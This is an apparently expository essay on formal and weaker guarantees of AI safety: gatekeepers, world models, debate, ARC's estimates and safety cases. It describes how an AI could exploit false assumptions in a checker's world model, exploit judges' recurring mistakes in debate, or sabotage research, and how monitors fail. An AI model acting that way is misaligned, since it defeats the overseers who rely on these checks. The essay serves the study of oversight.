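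Yao also argues that worst cases matter because a capable AI might search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input. But the hardness theorem is about a different worst case, the AI system whose safety is hardest to verify, and designers don't have to build that system.

### Are safe systems too rare to find?

Yao makes a more dramatic claim about ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Yao claims that the parameter settings that make a ReLU network robustly safe have "measure zero" among all possible settings. A line on a sheet of paper has measure zero in the same sense, because a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it.

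The claim is false as stated. One counterexample is a network with a single parameter w, which multiplies its input by w and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If inputs are between 0 and 1 and an output is harmful when it is above 10, then every w up to 10 is safe, and those values cover a large part of the number line.

Yao starts with a safe network and looks for a small change in its parameters that makes it unsafe. But Yao also treats the network's safety margin as a continuous function of the parameters, so a small enough change in the parameters changes the margin only slightly. If a network needs a margin of 1 and has a margin of 2, a small enough change can't make it unsafe. The argument therefore works only for networks that have exactly the margin they need.

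Yao also reports an experiment that is in tension with the theorem. Of 50,000 simple policies with random parameters, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing a hazard. That standard is laxer than the theorem's, and the result shows that safe policies were uncommon in this setting, which is very different from having measure zero.

Even if the claim were true, it would matter only if people chose parameters without regard to safety. Programmers write working spreadsheet programs even though almost no random string of characters is one. A design can also completely change the proportion of parameter settings that meet a requirement. Melo and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that should output a probability but might output any number. If its designers add a final step that forces every output to be between 0 and 1, every possible parameter setting meets that requirement.

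Rarity is a more reasonable worry for properties that nobody knows how to build in. Developers then depend on training to find suitable parameters, and experiments are needed to tell whether it does. Yao lists three ways forward: building systems that are "safe by construction", limiting capabilities, and accepting some risk.

### What different impossibility results exclude

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five classes according to how they work. The results also differ in what they exclude:

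| Class | Example | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rice's theorem | An algorithm that judges every program correctly | Proofs about programs that designers choose |
| Indistinguishability | Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about preferences | Inferring what people want from behaviour alone | Inferring it with further assumptions |
| Induction | "No free lunch" theorems | A learning method that does better than others averaged over all possible problems | Methods that suit the problems people actually have |
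| Trade-offs | Arrow's theorem | A voting rule that meets all of his conditions | Rules that give up at least one |
| Intractability | NP-hardness of checking networks | A fast method for every network, if P ≠ NP | Fast checks of particular networks |

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is true of a checker that must handle arbitrary systems, but not of a guarantee about one designed system under stated assumptions. Anyone relying on such a guarantee would still have to allow for the chance that the assumptions are false.

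They say one proof that people can't control AI holds only under "degenerate conditions" that involve self-reference, such as an order to disobey. They point out that the same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves.

Some newer results are about trade-offs. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer co-wrote, models an AI that gives a defender public advice, which an attacker can also read. It proves a trade-off between helping the defender and keeping the advice public. This limits what an AI can safely tell people but doesn't affect whether they can verify the AI.

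In autumn 2026 a Ukrainian news site published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). The article attributes the finding to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, but gives no authors, title or date. It presents Rice's theorem as one of two barriers to safe AI, and Rice published that theorem in the same journal in 1953, so the "study" may be Rice's own paper, reported as if it were new. If so, the theorem is genuine, but it doesn't support the headline.

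The article's other barrier is computing time. It calculates that a fast computer would take 8.4 quadrillion years to find the shortest route between 30 cities by trying every route. Scientific American's *Traveling Salesman* distinguishes between solving every such problem quickly and finding the shortest route for one particular set of cities. Most mathematicians think no method can do the first. In 2006 researchers did the second for 85,900 points on a computer chip, finding a route and proving that none was shorter without trying them all.

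## Can a proof about software cover the physical world?

The researchers who found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a chip could prove their answer because only the distances between the points mattered. A general AI would act on power stations, hospitals and people, and nobody has a complete list of what matters there. The scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI" relies on a world model to connect a proof about software to what happens outside the computer.

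The AI can be a huge neural network that nobody understands, because it never acts directly. It sends each proposal to software that lets it through only if a valid proof shows that the proposal meets the specification within the world model. Dalrymple (2024) calls this software a "gatekeeper" in *Safeguarded AI*, his plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research.

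### One decision on a power grid

Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand from moment to moment, so operators keep backup plants running at part power in case the wind drops. Dalrymple (2025) points out in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that this wastes renewable energy. He thinks AI could manage the grid with less waste, but that promising test results aren't enough for a system whose failure could black out a country.

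Suppose an AI proposes to run a gas plant at 250 megawatts (MW) for the next 15 minutes. The world model contains three assumptions:

- Demand will stay between 900 and 950 MW.
- Wind farms will be able to supply at least 620 MW, and operators can turn them down if there is too much wind.
- A battery holds 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) and can supply up to 100 MW.

The specification is that supply must meet demand throughout, and that the battery must end with at least 25 MWh in reserve.

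In the worst case, demand is 950 MW and wind supplies 620 MW, leaving a gap of 950 − 620 − 250 = 80 MW, which the battery can fill. Over 15 minutes the battery would use 20 MWh and have 30 MWh left. The proposal therefore meets the specification in every case the world model allows, and the gatekeeper approves it. If the AI had proposed 200 MW, the gap could have reached 130 MW, so no valid proof would exist and the gatekeeper would reject the proposal.

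A proof for a real grid would also have to account for voltage, frequency and broken power lines. Engineers might prefer to verify a whole controller once, before installing it, which is what Dalrymple describes for grids.

If the wind supply falls to 550 MW, the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to compare sensor readings with the world model and hand control to a simple, trustworthy backup controller if the two don't match. Switching everything off instead would not be safe on a grid or in a moving car. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, who helped run the ARIA programme, describes a version in which the gatekeeper checks only that, over the next few steps, the backup controller could still bring the system back to safety.

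A guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and a monitor is needed to check some of them. This answers critics who have asked why anyone with a guarantee would need a monitor.

The modellers need only a range for the wind power that contains the true value, not an exact prediction. Ammann calls such a model a "sound overapproximation", which means it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps for some things that can't. Wider ranges are safer but less useful. If the modellers can assume that the wind farms will supply at least 620 MW, the AI can run the gas plant at as little as 230 MW. If they assume nothing about the wind, the plant has to produce 850 MW, so the AI is of little use.

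### Why an untrusted AI could write the proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, make the much stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. Both also co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI.

Their main reason is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, so finding a valid one can require an enormous search. Checking one takes time roughly proportional to its length, and the checker for MetaMath, a system for writing formal proofs, is only 300 lines of Python. Even a superintelligence couldn't prove a falsehood, so people could ask one they didn't trust to write a program along with a proof that the program was safe, and then check the proof with a small program they did trust.

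Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into physical equipment. AI chips would run only programs that came with a proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without one. A terrorist who used an AGI to design a virus would then be blocked at several stages.

This is a good argument that we don't have to trust the prover. But a checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and an AI that can't fake a proof can still exploit a false assumption. Suppose the grid's battery has aged and holds 35 MWh instead of the 50 in the world model. Even with no intention to deceive, an AI rewarded for saving gas will favour plans that rely on the battery, because the world model makes them look safe.

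The words "only path" also combine two claims. One is that only proof can *guarantee* control, which is nearly true by definition. The other is that people can't control an AGI without a proof, which needs evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very probably find the vulnerabilities. Omohundro has since argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. This is wrong because the theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure that fits the axioms, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some harmless programs have no such proof. Omohundro's claim that complex systems are rarely secure by accident is more plausible.

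### What would the world model have to contain?

In one of the two critiques that Ammann considers most substantive, Andrew Dickson compares these proposals with the verification of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers obtained a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a computer crash caused by a defective transistor.

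Dickson's first objection is that scientists have no complete set of rules for physics, chemistry and biology from which to prove such things. He thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro replied that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable simplified models. This answers the objection for machines that people design to be predictable. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep transistors within the conditions where a simple model works. But it doesn't answer the objection for bodies or societies. The human body wasn't designed to be easy to model, and nobody can calculate what a drug does to a patient from the laws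 of particle physics.

He also said that Dickson and others had misunderstood the DNA example. He and Tegmark had in mind a list of permitted sequences, approved by a biosafety board, and a proof that the machine makes nothing else. This is far more practical, because the proof only has to cover a machine and a list. But the board still has to work out which sequences are safe, and it can't look up the answer for a new medicine. The original paper was more ambitious, describing AI that would synthesize a design only if it was "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues likewise give the example of an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's objection still applies to those versions.

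His second objection is that even perfect laws can't predict what a system will do unless someone has measured its starting conditions. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that precise starting conditions matter only for precise predictions, and that it is often enough to know that a quantity will stay below some limit. That works for the wind but much less well for a person. If the gatekeeper had to allow for everything we don't know about someone's body and mind, almost any action could have terrible results, so it would block nearly all of them.

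Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people are hard to model, and note that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and easy to interpret would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe whichever they choose. In the grid example, this range is customers using any amount of power between 900 and 950 MW. There is no such convenient range for what people might do with a chatbot's advice.

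They also argue that good enough world models must be possible if AI is dangerous at all. An AI that could take over the world would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so somebody could build a model that accurate. But to rule out disasters, a model has to cover every way of causing one, and a dangerous AI would need to understand only one of those ways. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form nobody could audit.

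Dickson's third objection is that people will, at best, get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be very useful, because operators can verify the system again at the end of each period and switch to a safe mode if verification fails. She also rejects his suggestion that advocates need to prove a failure rate of zero. A proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1% is still useful to engineers.

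She is right about both, but short guarantees have to be extremely reliable if people use many of them in a row. If the grid's world model has an independent one in 100,000 chance of being wrong in each quarter-hour, the chance of at least one error in a year is about 30%. A monitor would catch some of those errors in time, but a monitor would not help with an action whose harm appears much later, such as approving a drug that causes cancer after ten years.

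### Does the problem just move?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that he says about a million developers use. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks its advocates claim too much. He mainly objects that guaranteed safe AI hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone now has to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent that time asking directly what might go wrong and why.

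Dalrymple and colleagues had answered a similar point in their paper, writing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can argue about whether the wind might supply less than 620 MW, while an assumption in a neural network's training data can go unchallenged because nobody has noticed it.

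Moving the problem helps if it goes to people who can solve it. The grid's designers can leave the hard question about wind speeds to meteorologists, who have long records of them. Nobody has comparable records of everything that might follow from a general AI's advice. The specification raises the same difficulty, since no one has defined a good outcome for humanity.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that the parameters of a modern network are impossible to reason about. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro agreed that verifying such networks directly is unlikely to be practical, and said this was why he and his co-authors had proposed gatekeepers, which check a network's proposed actions without analyzing the network itself. That is a good answer if every action goes through the gatekeeper and people can specify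 what makes an action safe. The approach suits an action like "Run the gas plant at 250 MW" but not a page of medical advice.

His last objection was that people can easily turn a tool into an agent. Somebody will ask a problem-solving AI which action a robot should take next, repeat the question in a loop, and have the robot carry out each answer. Omohundro replied that formal methods could secure the hardware and infrastructure such an agent would need, but he conceded that even models small enough to run on a phone might become powerful enough to do harm. A gatekeeper that protects a grid does not restrain an AI that someone runs without a gatekeeper.

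### What people have verified so far

The best-known success is seL4, the central part of an operating system, which researchers described in 2009 with a formal proof of its correctness. The US defence research agency DARPA, through its HACMS programme, later put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Professional attackers tried at length to break in but failed to compromise the verified components. Tegmark and Omohundro say creating systems like seL4 took "gargantuan effort", and the effort has tended to grow quickly with the size of the system.

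Even a correct proof about software can fail to cover the computer that runs the software. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads one row of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in a neighbouring row. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it would miss this attack.

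Engineers can verify small neural networks by calculating, one layer at a time, the range of outputs that a given range of inputs can produce. But the calculated ranges can grow wider than the true ones. Suppose two parts of a network both copy an input x, which is between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each copy gives a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can make the final range too wide to be useful. Better methods also track how the values are related, but they need much more computation.

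For a network that controls a machine, engineers can instead look for a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as the system runs. The energy of a marble falls this way as it settles at the bottom of a bowl. If engineers can show that the quantity always falls, they don't have to trace every path the system might take to know that it settles down. An AI can search for the function, and a simpler program can check it.

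AI has improved verification most for ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate for verifying programs automatically had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Having an AI write new code together with its proof was harder, with success rates of 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team was using the approach on the messaging app Signal. The approach also avoids the problem of unreadable networks, because people run a program written by the network instead of the network itself.

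In a caution that Lummis (2026) circulated in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, the researcher Theodore Ehrenborg wrote that the most impressive AI-written proofs had been in mathematics and that the same techniques don't transfer directly to software.

Mathematical proofs have since become far more impressive. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Ehrenborg's caution may still hold for some kinds of software, but finding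 and checking very long proofs is no longer the main limit on what people can prove.

Mathematicians could trust this result without reading 17 million lines, as long as they trusted the checker and confirmed that the statement it had checked was the Riemann hypothesis, which takes a few lines to write down. A theorem that an AI will run a power grid safely has a much longer statement, because it includes the whole world model and the specification. People have to read both and judge whether they are true, and Lean can't do that for them.

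### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple's 2024 plan was to show that a gatekeeper could work in at least one valuable area, such as balancing a power grid or managing a supply chain. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies that they could get much of the benefit of advanced AI while using it only behind such safeguards. He estimated that they might accept this limit if the work took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

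As part of this, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the money was meant to produce would soon arrive anyway. He had come to think he would probably choose none of the applicants.

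The agency later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. It explained on the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make dangerous AI openly available, and that this was no longer possible. ARIA has also backed work on grids, including *ARIA SAGEflex*, which concerns AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries.

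Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and a new plan followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirms that the £18 million has gone to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann explains that the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, because AI had progressed faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The first reason is encouraging for anyone who wants proofs, because it means AI companies are developing much of the necessary skill without public money. The second is a setback for the original plan, which depended on nearly everyone agreeing to use gatekeepers.

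Cybersecurity is also an easier place to begin. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Its designers have to model the messages passing through it, but not the weather or the customers. Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and it has not yet shown that the approach works for the physical systems it set out to control.

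In her plan, she also accepts much of what Hatfield-Dodds said. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people examine those assumptions, for example by searching for counterexamples and unusual cases. For the grid, such a tool might find a winter evening ten years ago when the wind farms supplied only 580 MW. An engineer would then have to decide whether that could happen again.

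## What weaker guarantees are possible, and what do they assume?

Any proof about the physical world rests on assumptions that people have to judge for themselves. Cryptographers have written proofs that rest on such assumptions since the 1980s, and some AI safety researchers now want to do the same.

### What cryptographers settled for

Perfect secrecy is possible. A sender can encrypt the word YES by shifting each letter along the alphabet by a random number of places, using a secret key, which is a list of shifts that only the receiver shares. If the result is QRB, one key turns it back into YES, another turns it into CAT, and every key is equally likely. Someone who intercepts the message learns only its length, however powerful their computer is. But Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a scheme this strong needs a key at least as long as the message. To send a terabyte of files,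 people would first have to deliver a terabyte of random numbers by some other secure route.

Cryptographers made progress by settling for a weaker guarantee. They called a scheme secure if no attacker with realistic computing power could do noticeably better than guessing at telling which of two messages had been encrypted. They then proved that anyone who broke certain schemes could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large quantum computer would make it easy. But mathematicians have searched for decades for a fast method for ordinary computers without finding one, and if the assumption fails, cryptographers will know which schemes to replace.

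Shafi Goldwasser, who helped create that definition of security, founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in 2026 with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. RESI aims to make superintelligence "safe by design" by defining safety objectives precisely, working out which are achievable under stated assumptions, and inventing mechanisms that achieve them. It compares today's AI safeguards to early encryption schemes, which people repeatedly broke and patched.

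The comparison with cryptography is weakest on definitions. Secrecy has a one-sentence definition that few people dispute, but harm has no agreed definition. RESI answers that secrecy was once a vague idea too, and that definitions and mechanisms develop together. Cryptographers also write their own encryption programs, while nobody writes a neural network's parameters by hand, and the network itself may be the attacker. The assumptions behind AI guarantees tend to be about how training works, which changes with each new method and which researchers have studied for much less time than factoring.

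Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, is trying a similar approach. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which will develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI risks (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Coefficient Giving is funding it with US$10 million, and it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full research semester starts in January 2027. Tsimerman says in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence".

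Researchers have proposed several weaker guarantees. These mostly cover something narrower, such as honest predictions or correct answers, without defining a good outcome.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the main danger comes from AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that only predicts. It works as follows:

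1. Software rewrites the training text to record who said what. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", which is true. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go in as facts.
2. Training pushes the predictor towards the probability that each statement is true, given all the data. The predictor has to explain why people say things, instead of imitating them.
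3. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release.
4. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail asks the predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, H. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer.

The third step is meant to stop the predictor from acquiring goals. Suppose a predictor predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because customers react to the forecast by withdrawing their money. Rewarding forecasts for coming true would train the predictor to cause bank runs. Here the training data are fixed in advance, so the predictor gets no reward for causing the failure.

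Training involves chance, so it could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of H by more than a set amount. They prove that

Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R and C are defined over groups of predictors with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

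The proof takes only a few lines, because nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue for a small R using the example of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, its guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given one of those 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

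That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. But mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that underrates slow, cumulative harm could make most of those 10,000 mistakes for that one reason, and if one predictor in a thousand had that flaw, R would be about one in a thousand. According to the paper's appendix, the argument can fail if the training objective barely penalizes harmful errors.

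The most doubtful assumption is probably that C is small. The argument for it is that training gives no signal pointing towards harm, so it should not favour dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones. However, language models trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice, which nobody had rewarded. This experiment doesn't refute the assumption, because those models had learned to imitate people, which this design tries to avoid. It does show that training can favour a harmful pattern without any direct signal.

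A simpler result does not need C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal probabilities, and the system is then safe if the guardrail would be good enough with those probabilities. Any real predictor will fall short of them.

Bengio and colleagues also say what they have not established:

- that the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers
- that honest mistakes, caused by too little data or computing power, will be harmless
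- that people won't misuse an honest predictor
- that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions
- that the system resists hostile queries
- that an agent built on top of the predictor is safe
- that several such predictors are safe together
- that the predictor's stated beliefs include everything the network has learned

The paper leaves the definition of H to the designers, describes the rewriting software only by what it must achieve, and reports no experiments. The predictor can't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to train it from scratch.

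### A weak judge and strong debaters

Someone who can't check a claim directly can sometimes test the person making it. Suppose Priya says she can taste the difference between two brands of cola, and Sam, who can't, wants to test her. Sam flips a coin out of her sight to decide which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. If she is bluffing, she has about one chance in a million of getting 20 right in a row. Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. It lets a weak verifier check a much stronger prover, with a chance of error as small as the verifier likes.

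In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed something similar with two AIs that debate in front of a human judge. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with a million steps. One AI states the result at the halfway point, and the other says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half. After 20 rounds they reach a single step, which a person can check.

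This fails if the second AI knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Suppose a dishonest AI says that a 600-digit number is prime. It splits the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both AIs know that at least one of those claims is false. But neither can find a factor, so the honest AI doesn't know which range to challenge. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had seen it in experiments by 2020.

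Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules of debate. One AI, the prover, still splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it gains only if it is right. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimate.

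For the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 1% chance of containing the factor. The prover can't locate the factor any better, so whichever range it picks probably doesn't contain it. The estimate is then off by one percentage point, and the prover gains almost nothing.

The theorem shows that an honest prover that can answer every part correctly earns at least a known minimum on average, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that, for any prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power can keep the prover's average reward down roughly in proportion to how often its answers are wrong. So if training finds the best strategy for each side, the prover should end up answering nearly every question correctly.

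The first half needs the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, and ρ is 4. A mathematical proof has a ρ of 100 if a mistake in any one of its 100 steps ruins it. Without stability an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof assistant for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

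Even stable arguments can require many debates and a lot of computing power. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ at 4 and ten rounds, about a million debates are needed. The bound on the estimator's computing power also contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

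For safety, the most doubtful assumption is that the person in the last round judges correctly. If people repeatedly make the same mistake, training will teach the prover to exploit it. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so a prover that is right 99.9% of the time might be wrong on the questions where errors do the most damage. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters who follow the rules can disclose information they shouldn't.

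The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Experiments with language models have given some signs that simpler forms of debate help judges reach accurate answers, but how to train models with this protocol is still an open question.

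Results like this are *asymptotic guarantees*. According to Shallow Review's *Theory*, the aim is to prove that a safety process will meet some specification in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is looking for such guarantees and funds work on debate and on worst-case guarantees about behaviour. A guarantee in the limit doesn't establish how much data is enough, so that has to be determined by experiment. AISI says experts widely disagree about whether stronger verification is practical.

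### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large neural networks. It wants to estimate from a network's parameters how often the network would do something catastrophic, without waiting for a catastrophe to happen. Developers could then train the network until the estimate was acceptably low.

Suppose a model does something terrible only when 30 internal switches are all on, and each switch is on for half of all inputs. If nothing links the switches, the chance that all 30 are on is 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Testers would need about three billion clean trials to show that the rate was that low, but anyone who could read the switches could calculate the rate at once. This is a *heuristic argument*, which treats things as unrelated unless there is a known reason to link them. It isn't a proof, because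 the switches may be linked in a way nobody has noticed. If all 30 respond to the date, for example, the true chance could be as high as one in two.

ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher illustrates this with the task of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 100 numbers and 60 of them do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 60%. ARC's method starts at 50%, since there is no obvious reason to favour even or odd, and treats the sample as evidence about those 100 numbers only. Its estimate rises by about a millionth of a percentage point, which leaves it much closer to the truth than 60%.

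ARC conjectures that a method of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling on networks with random parameters. It has found such a method for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. For most random parameters, the method estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling.

But developers don't use random networks, and training creates the kind of hidden links that make heuristic arguments fail. ARC's most doubtful assumption is that it can find those links without too much computation. It believes that every surprising pattern in a computation has an explanation, and it hopes to use these explanations in its estimates. Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that ARC can find them, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's parameters were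 scrambled like that, studying them wouldn't reveal the links, so ARC plans to watch the links form during training.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still thinks the work is worth doing, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

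Success would also leave open what counts as catastrophic or good, which ARC's researcher calls the most neglected part of the agenda. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals estimate the chance of rare outputs in real models better than simple sampling does. ARC has since moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

| Approach | What it would guarantee | What it assumes | What researchers have tried on real models |
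|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor without goals | Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them | Nothing yet |
| Prover-estimator debate | Training rewards correct answers, on average | People judge the last step correctly, and good arguments are stable | Simpler forms of debate |
| ARC's estimates | A good estimate of how often a model does something catastrophic, but no proof | The links inside a trained network have explanations that are cheap to find | Estimating the chance of rare outputs |

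All three concern how a system learns or computes, whereas guaranteed safe AI puts a checker between the system and the world. Unlike the off-switch theorem, none of them requires the machine to be unsure of what people want.

### Putting proofs and evidence together

A developer with one of these theorems would still have to argue that its assumptions hold for a particular model. AISI calls such an argument a *safety case*. It sets out, step by step, why developers can safely train or use an AI system in one setting. The idea comes from older industries. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil rigs since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people.

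The simplest safety case for an AI is that it isn't capable enough to do severe harm, which developers can support with tests. That argument stops working as models improve. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes what might replace it for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the AI good at debate.
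2. An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The AI will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The job can tolerate some mistakes.

A theorem like the one by Brown-Cohen and colleagues supports the second claim. Developers need experiments for the first, continued checks for the third, and a judgement about the job for the fourth. If reviewers are 95% sure of each claim, they can be at least 80% sure of all four. The fourth claim rules out jobs in which a single mistake could be catastrophic, so the case would need further guarantees to cover those jobs.

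Setting out the claims separately also lets researchers work on them in parallel. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI does this by dividing broad claims into smaller problems that researchers can tackle, some with proofs and some with experiments.

OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The protection this gives depends on how hard the reviewers look for mistakes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years.

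## Would a guarantee survive the system's changing itself?

A safety case covers a system as it was when reviewers examined it, so engineers who modify an aircraft have to revise its safety case. A general AI might change its own program or build its successor, and might do so far more often than any review board meets.

The proof about the thermostat assumes the rule that the heater runs when the reading is below 20 °C. If the thermostat changed the rule to say 25 °C, the proof would still be correct, but only about the old program, which would no longer be running. A lasting guarantee therefore also has to cover the changes a system makes to itself.

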